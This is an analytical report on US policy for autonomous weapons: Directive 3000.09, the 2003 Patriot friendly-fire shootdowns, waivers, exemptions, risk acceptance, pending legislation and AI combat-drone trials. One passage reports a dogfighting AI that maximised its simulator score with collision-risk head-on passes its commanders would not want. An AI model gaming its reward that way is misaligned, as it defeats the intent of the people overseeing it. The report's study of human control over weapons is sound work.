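Lawyers reviewing a weapon cannot decide in advance whether a particular attack will be lawful. The law forbids commanders to launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the target is a launcher, for example, that judgment depends on who is near it and how much military advantage destroying it would bring at the time, which the lawyers cannot know a year earlier.

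With an ordinary guided missile, the commander can make this judgement about one chosen target, but with the loitering munition, the commander has to make it for every launcher the munition might find in the box. If the box includes a market that is empty at dawn and crowded by nine, the attack may be lawful only because of the time limit. The directive therefore requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, even after lawyers have approved the weapon.

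### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Because limits and legal reviews leave these decisions to people, the directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz explains that this does not mean a person must approve each shot, although many officials and journalists think it does. The directive's drafters deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop".

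In Horowitz's account, people can exercise their judgement before the weapon selects a target. A commander authorises force, and an operator decides to launch the missile or switch the Phalanx gun to automatic. The officer who drew the box around the air-defence vehicles and the crew that launched the munitions would both have exercised judgement in this sense. American officials have opposed the alternative phrase "meaningful human control" because they think it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons allow, let alone unguided ones such as artillery shells, which nobody can call back after firing.

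The vagueness is intentional. In a 2016 statement that Tan cites, American diplomats told the United Nations that the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. A gun shooting down missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a robot tank in a town. But the International Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version of the directive explains what level is appropriate. It also criticises the 2023 version for dropping several references to "loss of control". The clinic prefers the word "control" because it covers the physical ability to stop a weapon as well as the decision to use it.

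Senior officials judging one weapon at a time can work with a flexible standard, but a tester can't measure "appropriate" until somebody defines it for that weapon. An older American rule shows the risk of leaving it undefined. It required air-defence systems to operate under "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined either. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that developers and users confidently declared they had met the requirement even when it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

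The Senate's draft defence bill would make the standard more concrete. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to allow supervision, include ways to intervene or end an engagement, provide enough monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. Testers could check each requirement. Taken literally, the requirement for a way to intervene would rule out the future missile that Horowitz uses to illustrate proper human judgement, because nobody could overrule it after launch. The committee may not have meant to go that far, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon.

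In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried rewrite of the directive could endanger American troops. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from software that only recommends targets. He also warned that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting allied troops or civilians, to get the host country to restrict American use of its bases. The United States has already had serious friendly-fire accidents with a highly automated weapon, and investigators studied them closely.

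### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot is a ground-based Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under today's definitions.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defense secretary, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported that in a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly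 tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

The first aircraft lost, in March, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Patriot crew saw a symbol on the screen showing an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. They sent the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft and got no reply. The track met every criterion for a missile, so they fired, in compliance with their rules of engagement for self-defence.

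The software had applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were too broad. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the criteria had contributed to the accident, along with a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and rules of engagement that were not robust enough. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the criteria covered missiles from all over the world. A narrower set based on the missiles Iraq had might have excluded the Tornado.

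The battery was also cut off from other units, which the British inquiry called "autonomous" operation and listed as a factor. Parts of its communications system were still on their way to the Gulf, FlightGlobal reported, and its operators were newly trained. According to The Cove, the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after it was classified as a missile. A crew in contact with other units might have used that time to find out that a friendly aircraft was returning to base.

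### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was lost, commanders looked for a way to check each target again before firing. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it could track and classify a target without firing at it.

In April, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. When the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it turned on its seeker and found a Navy F-18.

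The equipment carried out the order, but the result was not what the officer intended. The officer understood "ready" as a step before the decision to shoot, but a ready launcher was the last condition the software required before firing. Commanders had added a safety step without changing the program, and the officer either didn't know how the two would interact or forgot under pressure. A drill with one false track could have revealed the problem.

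An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because there had been enough evidence to call off the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers that unfair hindsight because the crews in both shootdowns acted as the Army had trained them.

### Rare errors and trusting crews

The Defense Science Board identified three main weaknesses. First, the electronic identification system performed very poorly. Second, air-defence units did not share enough information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Third, Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine ballistic missile engagements.

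At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier would raise mostly false alarms. If it recognised all nine missiles and mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would give nine real alarms and 41 false ones, so a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong about four times in five. Patriot did better, but by Hawley's count two of its 11 engagements still hit friendly aircraft.

Testing alone could not have ruled out such accidents. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot units could observe every flight, they would have had almost 2.5 million chances to make a mistake. That is an upper bound, but the board also thought the number was in the millions. One error per million observations would be enough to produce two or three accidents. To show with 90 percent confidence that the error rate was no higher, testers would need about 2.3 million observations without an error. The board sensibly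 recommended other protection as well, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

Exercises had already exposed the weakness in electronic identification many times, so better testing would have revealed nothing new in this case. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve and support to fix it.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, looked at the crews. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, a much simpler environment than the crowded air over a battlefield. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the mode. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 led the Army to trust the automation too much, even as it cut training and staffed crews with less experienced soldiers.

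Hawley had warned of these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he was not a neutral observer. But after the shootdowns, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened".

The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. Hawley agrees that Patriot gave its crews too few chances to influence an engagement, but he doubts that people can reliably supervise a machine that is almost always right. The general who asked for his study described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". Operators lose concentration during the long quiet periods, and when something goes wrong they need time to work out what is happening.

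After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This made another friendly-fire accident less likely, but it in effect took Patriot out of the fighting, because there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile arrives. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the danger of this restriction was never tested.

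### Why Patriot would be exempt today

Directive 3000.09 did not exist in 2003. If the Army introduced Patriot now, the directive would probably exempt its normal uses from senior review. Semi-automatic mode would be exempt because it is semi-autonomous. Automatic mode fits the exemption for supervised weapons that intercept urgent attacks on bases with people in them, including the battery's own position. That exemption covers only firing at materiel, but military materiel includes aircraft, even when people are inside.

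The Army might need the review if it used automatic mode to protect a wide area instead of a particular base. The exemption also assumes that the crew could stop an engagement in time. Officials might accept a stop button as proof of this, even though Patriot's crews could abort an interceptor in flight and still shot down the F-18. An exempt system would have to undergo realistic testing, which could include friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment, but the senior officials would not have to see the results.

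### Whether training or software should carry intent

One response to the Patriot accidents is to rely less on software to represent what commanders want and more on training and tactics. Soldiers can learn the purpose of a mission, and an officer can change a procedure in an afternoon. CSIS wants the military to include autonomous systems in training and exercises from the start, so that doctrine develops along with the technology. The directive also requires the services to certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement.

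The British inquiry partly supports this view. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists eight contributory factors, and only the missile classification criteria clearly concern the software's logic. The others include crew training, rules of engagement, aircraft routes and orders, so better procedures could have saved the Tornado without any change to the software.

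The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the opposing case in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). It argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to enemy tricks are "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and that by the time troops receive a weapon, its design has largely determined how well they can oversee it. The group therefore wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, to show where a system can be trusted and where it is most likely to fail.

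The F-18 case favours the second argument. Commanders had tried to fix the problem with tactics alone, and their standby procedure failed because it did not fit the way the software worked. Even a very well-trained crew can apply its judgement only at the points where the weapon's designers have allowed for it.

Software has the opposite weakness. Planners can load rules into a weapon, as the Air Force did with Golden Horde's permitted plays, but only for situations they have thought of. For the air-defence order, it makes sense for the software to enforce the box, the deadline and the no-strike zone, which a tired crew might forget. The crew should learn why the commander wants the launchers destroyed, so that it knows when to call the munitions off. If nobody can reach the munitions after launch, that knowledge can affect only the decision to launch and the limits set beforehand.

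Training of this kind is expensive. Hawley found that the Army had improved Patriot instruction after 2003 by accepting that the system could be wrong and teaching operators to question its classifications. But it had not made the courses much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In 2017 he reported that incidents like those in Iraq still happened in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the test script.

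## Waivers, exemptions and tests that are never required

If the Army introduced Patriot today, it could probably skip the senior review without a waiver, because a rule exempts that kind of weapon. A waiver is a dated decision by a named official, and since December 2025 Congress has had to be told about waivers of the senior review. But an exemption may leave only a note in a programme office's files.

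An official can waive a requirement that applies to a weapon, or a rule can exempt a whole class of weapons. Some requirements cover only programmes above a certain cost or on certain buying routes, so they never apply to a cheap or fast purchase. A programme can also do the check and find a danger, but if an official accepts the remaining risk, troops receive the weapon with a known fault.

| What happens | Who decides | Grounds | Who must be told | What still applies |
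|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver of the senior review | Deputy secretary of defense | Urgent military need | Congressional defense committees, within 30 days | Testing, legal review and the directive's design rules |
| Waiver of live-fire tests | Secretary of defense | Full tests would be impractical and unreasonably expensive | Congress, with a plan for evaluating the weapon another way | Operational testing |
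| Exemption from the senior review | The programme, when it classifies its weapon | The intended use fits an exempt category | Nobody outside the department | Testing, legal review and human judgement |
| Requirement never triggered | The official who approves the buying route | The programme is too small, or its route has lighter rules | Usually nobody | The service's own tests |
| Accepted risk | The programme manager or a more senior acquisition official | Reducing the risk further would cost too much money, time or performance | The users' representative, for the more serious risks | Tracking of the hazard while the weapon is in service |

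### The urgent-need waiver

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The request must come from the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs or one of the under secretaries for policy, acquisition and engineering. These officials carry out the reviews, but a service that wants a waiver needs to persuade only one of them to ask for it, even if the others would have refused to approve the weapon.

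The directive does not define an urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. It also does not require the waived review to take place once the need has passed.

The waiver covers the paragraph that requires senior approval and the section that lists what the officials must verify. It does not cover the separate section on testing, which applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. The services must still arrange a legal review and train operators, because those duties are in other parts of the directive. The 2023 text lets the deputy secretary waive the whole senior review, including the officials' check that lawyers have finished their work, although Breaking Defense wrote that the deputy secretary can waive "most aspects" of it.

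Suppose a war begins and the Army wants 500 launcher-hunting munitions within a month. If the deputy secretary waives both reviews, the Army must still test the munition realistically and keep its engagements within the commander's limits, but no senior official outside the Army has to look at the evidence. It also becomes less certain that testing will finish before fielding. The fielding review normally ensures this, and the directive's testing section does not require it. The Army would instead have to rely on the department's general instruction on operational testing, which requires suitable tests of urgent purchases before deployment.

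### Live-fire tests

Congress wrote a different waiver into section 4172 of Title 10, the law on live-fire testing. In live-fire tests, crews fire real munitions at a vehicle or aircraft to see how well it protects the people using it, or fire a new munition at a realistic target to see how much damage it does. A covered programme must finish these tests before it goes beyond low-rate production.

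The secretary can waive the full tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The secretary must normally do this before Milestone B, and must explain how the department will evaluate the weapon instead. For a vehicle or aircraft, testers might fire at separate components and use computer models to estimate the effect on the whole. The president can suspend this section of the law altogether in time of war or mobilisation.

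Many autonomous weapons will never need this waiver. The protection tests apply to major systems with features that protect their users, which a drone with nobody on board lacks. The damage tests apply to munitions programmes that count as major systems or that plan to buy more than a million rounds. The order for 14,000 Neros drones meets neither condition. At about $5,000 per drone, the price planned for the first Gauntlet, it would cost about $70 million, well below the cost threshold for a major system.

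Even where the damage tests apply, they mostly do not show whether a munition can identify its target. Firing a munition at an old launcher shows whether the warhead can destroy it, but not whether the munition would have picked that launcher out from a row of fuel trucks.

### The Barrier Removal Board

In its AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) created a much broader power to waive requirements. Hegseth ordered the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that Congress did not write into law. The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to be eliminated, along with data sharing, contracting and hiring.

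The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09, and it is unclear whether the board could waive the senior review. The directive is internal policy, which would ordinarily make it non-statutory. The memo also required the department's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo's instructions. An official could therefore reasonably argue that the board may set the directive aside.

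The argument against this is somewhat stronger. The directive lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review, but only for urgent needs, and the memo does not amend that rule. Lawyers usually read a general power as leaving a specific procedure in place unless the text clearly replaces it. The board also belongs to an under secretary, who ranks below the deputy secretary.

Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that the team can escalate obstacles to the deputy secretary. The board might therefore refer a delayed senior review to the deputy secretary, who can waive it, without needing to claim that power itself.

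The board may have more effect on testing. The deputy secretary's urgent-need waiver does not cover the directive's testing section, but that section is also non-statutory, as are the manual that requires a hidden set of test images and the instruction that requires a demonstration for middle-tier programmes. Federal law requires the initial operational test of a major programme, but a small drone's tests depend mostly on the department's own rules, so the board could in principle waive far more of them.

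The department might also avoid having to tell Congress about a waiver by the board. The law requires notice of any waiver "under" Directive 3000.09 or its successor. If the board excused a munition from the directive's tests, the department could say that the waiver fell under the January memo instead. The committees could reasonably reply that the waived rule still came from the directive, but they would first have to learn of the waiver.

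In the memo, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, but in AI research the word usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. On that reading, he was ranking speed above ensuring that a weapon acts as its commander intended. He also wanted the newest AI models delivered to the forces within 30 days of their public release, which leaves testers little time to examine them.

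The memo also called for models free of supplier usage policies that might restrict lawful military use, and for contracts to allow "any lawful use". When Anthropic would not drop its restrictions, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. A supplier's terms can restrict a weapon's use, and no board can waive them, even though they are not one of the department's own checks on the weapon.

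### Counter-drone weapons and the "risk of inaction"

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of November 2026 pressures the officials who run the checks but does not formally waive any. They must report to Joint Interagency Task Force 401 each "risk of inaction" they record. "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions", Hegseth wrote, according to Vincent.

Unidentified drones are a real threat to American bases. They have repeatedly flown over them, sometimes reportedly in coordinated swarms that stayed for long periods. A base commander who waits months for permission to use a jammer has a legitimate complaint, and a record of delays could show which office is causing them.

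But Vincent does not report any matching duty to record the risks of approval. A safety officer creates an entry in the task force's files by holding up a gun that might fire at a friendly helicopter, but not by approving it. Under the January memo, an office that refuses a data request from the chief digital and AI office similarly has seven days to justify its refusal. Rules like these can expose lazy refusals, but they also make it harder to refuse for a good reason that is difficult to prove.

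The corrected copy of the memo omits the line about "a fielding review." According to its footnote, the correction removed references to a deputy general counsel for the unmanned portfolio. That suggests a narrow change, though the omission could also mean that Hegseth had dropped the review. The Pentagon did not immediately respond when Vincent asked what had prompted the correction.

Most weapons covered by the memo would probably be exempt from the senior review anyway, so the pressure matters most for borderline cases. A programme office that wrongly calls a gun exempt saves months and has no delay to report.

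### Exemptions and small programmes

Congress has tried to track waivers but has done much less to track exemptions. A programme is supposed to document its decision that a weapon falls into one of the directive's four exempt categories, but the directive does not require anyone to send that record to Congress.

Section 1066 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025 requires a yearly report with four lists: the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those excused from review by waiver, those still under review and those that failed. A weapon that its own service had classed as exempt would not have appeared on any of them. A year later Congress widened the last three lists to include legal reviews. An exempt weapon might now appear while lawyers are examining it, or if they reject it or their review is waived, but it drops off the lists once they approve it.

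Programmes that fall below a threshold are even harder to follow than those granted waivers, because there may be no decision to record. A $5,000 drone needs no waiver from the live-fire law, and a small munition can stay off the operational test director's oversight list without the director deciding to exclude it. Many programmes are small or fast for good reasons, and full oversight of every one would overwhelm the testers. But Congress may not know that a check was never triggered, which makes it harder to question officials about it than about a waiver.

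### Accepting the remaining risk

Engineers often find a hazard that they cannot remove at a reasonable cost. The Department of Defense handles these cases through Military Standard 882E, its general method for system safety, which designers of autonomous weapons must follow. Designers are supposed to remove each hazard if they can, and otherwise reduce it as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. An official must then accept the remaining risk before the weapon exposes anyone to it.

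The standard rates each hazard by how bad the result could be and how likely it is. A catastrophic result is a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one is a permanent partial disability, injuries that put three or more people in the hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal results include injuries that make someone miss a day of work and losses of at least $100,000, and anything less is negligible.

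The probabilities below are the standard's suggested figures for the life of one item, and a programme can use others if it documents them.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
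| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the department's engineering rules, only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high risk. A programme executive officer, who runs a group of related programmes, can accept a serious one. The programme manager can accept medium and low risks. A user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk, but the standard does not require anyone to tell Congress.

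Suppose engineers find that a strong gust just after launch can turn the launcher-hunting munition back towards its own crew with the warhead armed, and estimate that this will happen to one munition in 2,000. The hazard is classed as catastrophic because it could kill someone and as remote because of its estimated probability, which together make it a serious risk. The programme executive officer can accept that risk if the soldiers' representative agrees. If the estimate were one in 500, the risk would be high and the decision would go to the service's top acquisition official. The programme manager could accept the risk only if the engineers brought the chance below one in a million, perhaps by adding a second sensor that disarms the warhead.

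The person who signs therefore depends on an estimate that flight tests may not be able to confirm. A munition that turned back once in 500 flights would have a 63 percent chance of completing 230 test flights without turning back. The engineers, who work for the programme that wants the lower rating, would have to rely on wind-tunnel results, calculations and experience with similar designs.

The "remote" row also covers an extremely wide range of probabilities. In an order of 14,000 munitions, a chance of one in 2,000 would mean about seven turning back, while a chance of one in 500,000 would probably mean none. Both risks are rated "serious", and the same officer can accept either. The rating should therefore include the expected number of accidents in the whole order, because an officer who saw only the word "serious" would miss the difference.

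The standard treats software differently because past failures are a poor guide to how often new software will fail. It classifies software by how much control it has and how bad the result could be. If software can cause a death and nobody can intervene to prevent it, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. If this work is incomplete, the programme must record a high risk. The manager must then either pay for the work or prepare the case for the service's top acquisition official to accept the risk.

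Barring managers from skipping safety work and then accepting the resulting risk is one of the better safeguards for a weapon that selects its own targets, but it is less useful when the weapon relies on a neural network. Engineers can read every line of the code that runs the network without learning why it mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher, because the mistake comes from millions of numbers set during training.

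Accepting a risk can be the right decision. A crew under fire from an enemy battery may be much safer with a munition that turns back once in 2,000 flights than with no munition at all. The risk-acceptance process at least requires someone to describe the danger in writing and sign for it, which an exemption does not.

### What Congress should have been told

Three laws require the department to report to the congressional defense committees on the directive. Section 251 of the 2024 defense act requires it to notify them of changes to the text and explain the reasons. If Hegseth met the White House's early September 2026 deadline for a new version, the committees should have received that explanation by early October, though the public has not seen a new directive.

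The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires the yearly lists. The first report, due by 31 December 2025, had to cover all earlier periods that the secretary considered relevant. It should therefore have shown whether anyone had ever approved, refused or waived a review of such a weapon, although the phrase "as determined by the Secretary" leaves some room to omit the earliest years. The second report is due on 31 December 2026 and the last at the end of 2029.

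*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* added a requirement that the Defense Department notify congressional committees of each waiver. Each notice must include a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. The committees can't block a waiver under this law, and they may learn of one after troops have started using the weapon. But the department would find it difficult to defend a waiver as urgent if it told the committees the waiver would last ten years.

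The yearly reports and the waiver notices must be unclassified, though the department can put details in a classified annex. Neither law explicitly requires the department to publish them. The public-access law that POGO cited in the dispute over test reports might also apply to these documents.

The public record contains almost nothing about what the department has reported. In March 2026, nearly three months after the first yearly report was due, the Congressional Research Service described all three duties but did not say whether the department had delivered that report. The Service also did not mention any waiver that a deputy secretary had granted.

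Older statements don't establish whether the review was ever waived. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had been "required to undergo" it. That would be true if no weapon had qualified for review or, as Breaking Defense pointed out, if the deputy secretary had waived the requirement. In January 2023 an official told civil society groups that he could not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch, which argued that more transparency was needed to build trust.

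Two changes in the research service's wording suggest that the United States may be developing lethal autonomous weapons or may already have them. In January 2025, the service wrote that the country was "not known" to have such weapons in its inventory. In the March 2026 edition, it dropped that sentence and wrote only that senior officials had not confirmed whether the country had developed them or was doing so. It also stopped asking whether the United States should "initiate or accelerate" development and asked instead whether it should "slow or accelerate" it, which implies that development has started. However, the analyst may simply have become more cautious, and neither edition cites evidence that such a weapon has been fielded.

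### The Senate's text and the 2027 defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would replace some of the department's discretion with law. According to the Arms Control Association, it largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June 2026. The committee also used substantial parts of another bill, and its wording may differ from the Coons-Reed bill on particular points. The Coons-Reed bill is still the best detailed guide to what putting the review into law could involve, and some of its provisions are looser than the current directive's.

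The Coons-Reed bill would require the first review before prototyping or formal development, which would close the gap for rapid prototypes that never have a preliminary design review. It would also heavily burden a company that builds a drone in three weeks for a trial, especially as the bill would extend the reviews to AI capabilities that are not weapons.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would carry out the first review alone and the second in consultation with the Vice Chairman. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition would lose their right to refuse. Hegseth told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up the Barrier Removal Board, so the same office would verify weapons and clear obstacles to them.

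| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who decides | Three officials each time | One under secretary, who consults the Vice Chairman before fielding |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon changes substantially | Three years |
| Urgent-need waiver | Covers the whole senior review | Covers only the updated legal review |
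| Exempt weapons | Must still undergo testing | Fall outside the bill's testing rules |

The three-year limit is an improvement for software that drifts or faces new decoys, because someone would have to re-examine the weapon even if its maker had changed nothing. But a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon would also count as verified. The bill's review rules do not define that phrase, and a service could try to apply it to a munition with a retrained target-recognition model.

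The directive allows officials to waive the senior review for an urgent need, but it still requires a legal review. The bill has no such general power to waive the senior review. It would let the under secretary temporarily waive the updated legal review required before fielding if the weapon is going to a real conflict or there is a "compelling national interest". That would relax the legal check when a weapon was most likely to be used near civilians.

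The bill's exceptions could matter even more. Its policy on human oversight would exempt supervised weapons that intercept urgent attacks, without the directive's condition that they defend a base, ship or vehicle with people in it. The bill's testing rules apply only to systems covered by that policy, so a weapon like Patriot would appear to be exempt from those too. The directive would still require tests unless the department removed that requirement. The testing exemption may be a drafting mistake, because the senators clearly wanted more testing overall.

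Another exception would cover weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The secretary would have to find, after a review, that such a weapon was safer and more reliable for its purpose than verified alternatives under constant human supervision. The secretary would also have to notify the defense committees, any of which could object within 30 days. Unlike the present law on waivers, this would give Congress a real chance to stop a weapon before it was used.

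The committee's proposed repository of failures and near misses would let officials learn about accidents like the 2025 drone-boat collision without depending on leaked videos. It would be most useful if it also covered exempt weapons, since the Patriot shootdowns involved a kind of system that senior officials would probably not review today.

Other Democrats have proposed different limits. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's draft to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. A separate bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin, summarised in Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), would prohibit autonomous lethal force without strict human oversight unless the secretary personally signed a waiver. Some of the waivers would require evidence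 that the AI made no more errors than people do. That comparison is sensible but would be difficult to make, because the military would need thousands of trials of the weapon and good records of human mistakes in similar attacks.

The committee sent its version of the defense bill to the full Senate on 15 June 2026 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Congress was still working on the bill in early December. The two chambers must agree on one text, and the House version is less specific about autonomous weapons, so negotiators could still weaken or drop the Senate's rules.

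### The case for speed and the case for binding rules

Hegseth argues for speed because delay also kills people. A base without a working defence against drones remains in danger while its gun is awaiting approval. The January memo describes military AI as a race in which the side that learns fastest wins, and says small teams should give operators new tools and collect their feedback within days. Rigid rules can also make a weapon less effective. After the F-18 was lost in 2003, requiring Air Force approval before every shot made Patriot safer for pilots but nearly useless against missiles.

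This is a good argument for some kind of waiver, because without one a commander facing an unexpected weapon might have to either break the law or leave troops undefended. It is a weaker argument for the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements without an emergency.

There is also little public evidence that the senior review has delayed any weapon.

Supporters of binding rules want the limits in law because the department can change its own policy at any time. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls on Congress to do this in the 2027 defense bill. Recent events support their view. In January 2026 a memo made much of the department's testing policy open to waiver, and in June the White House ordered the directive rewritten. The initial operational test is more secure because it is in statute, but Congress has since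 created a way around it too.

Laws are slow to correct, a serious drawback for a technology that changes every few months. If Congress passed the Coons-Reed exceptions with a drafting mistake, it could last for years. A short law might avoid much of this problem by requiring realistic tests before fielding and notice to Congress of every waiver, whichever board or official granted it. The department could keep the technical details in manuals that it can update.

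## The Air Force's combat drones followed through the stages

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to send into battle alongside crewed fighters. The programme grew out of years of research on software that can fly a fighter. Its first production orders came in June 2026. It is much better funded than any small-drone purchase, so a lack of money cannot explain most of the gaps in its evidence.

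### Software that learned to dogfight

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to find out whether pilots would trust software in a close-range air fight. In August 2020 eight teams entered programs in a tournament of simulated, guns-only dogfights. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none.

The score overstates the software's ability. The simulator gave it the exact position of its opponent, which real sensors cannot provide. Heron's program had learned by trial and error, and it often flew almost head-on at the other aircraft and fired at very close range. Air Force training rules forbid such passes because the two aircraft may collide. The program was reliable in the simulator and did what the scoring rewarded, but a commander who wanted the aircraft to return would have given those passes a lower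 score.

DARPA and the Air Force next moved the work to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that its computers can imitate other aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023 they flew it 21 times with AI pilots in control, and the last flights included dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two jets passed within about 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout, ready to take over, but did not have to during the dogfights. The software also had to follow the training rules for human pilots, such as keeping a minimum distance, and separate safeguards on the aircraft limited what the software could command.

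Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. This was an impressive pace for an aircraft with people on board, and it let the engineers fix faults soon after seeing them. But the flights are weak evidence of reliability because they tested a series of different programs. Even if one unchanged program had flown all 21 perfectly, the results would show only that its success rate was at least about 0.90, at 90 percent confidence.

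The researchers studied trust separately, using an L-29 jet trainer with sensors in the cockpit. They recorded pilots' physiological responses and where the pilots looked while they managed a wider battle on a display instead of flying the jet. A pilot who keeps looking up to check on the aircraft presumably does not trust it yet, but one who never looks up may have good reason to trust it or may just be too busy. Neither measure shows whether pilots could predict what the aircraft would do.

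### The Valkyrie and the modified F-16s

Unlike the X-62A, which always carried a safety pilot who could take over, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, made by Kratos, is an uncrewed jet. In July 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory flew one for three hours from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida with machine-learning software in control. The flight tested layers of safety software that had to do some of the safety pilot's job, and the AI had to solve a tactical problem in the air. A single flight could show that the system worked, but it wasn't enough to estimate how often it would fail.

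In a third effort, Project VENOM, the Air Force began modifying several ordinary F-16s so that a pilot could switch autonomy software on and off in flight. The additional aircraft allow more test flights, and the pilot can take over when the software makes a mistake that would destroy an uncrewed Valkyrie.

These experiments are less direct evidence about the new combat drones than their timing suggests. Aviation Week's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* describes VENOM as a way to evaluate future capabilities, including AI, while the CCA programme prioritises quick fielding. The software in the first production aircraft may therefore be quite different from the programs tested in dogfights over California. The research made officials confident that software could fly a jet in combat manoeuvres, but it did not test the aircraft they later bought.

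### Two airframes, and software sold separately

In early 2024 the Air Force gave design contracts to five companies: Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. In April it chose Anduril and General Atomics for detailed design, manufacturing and flight tests. The other three stayed in a pool of more than 20 companies that could compete for later work, including production, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*.

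Neither aircraft had flown when the Air Force made that choice, but both drew on earlier designs. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) reports that Anduril had bought a company already developing a large drone called Fury, and that General Atomics based its bid on an experimental drone, the XQ-67A. The Air Force was committing only to build test aircraft, so it needed little proof of reliability. Keeping two makers also gave it a fallback if one design turned out badly.

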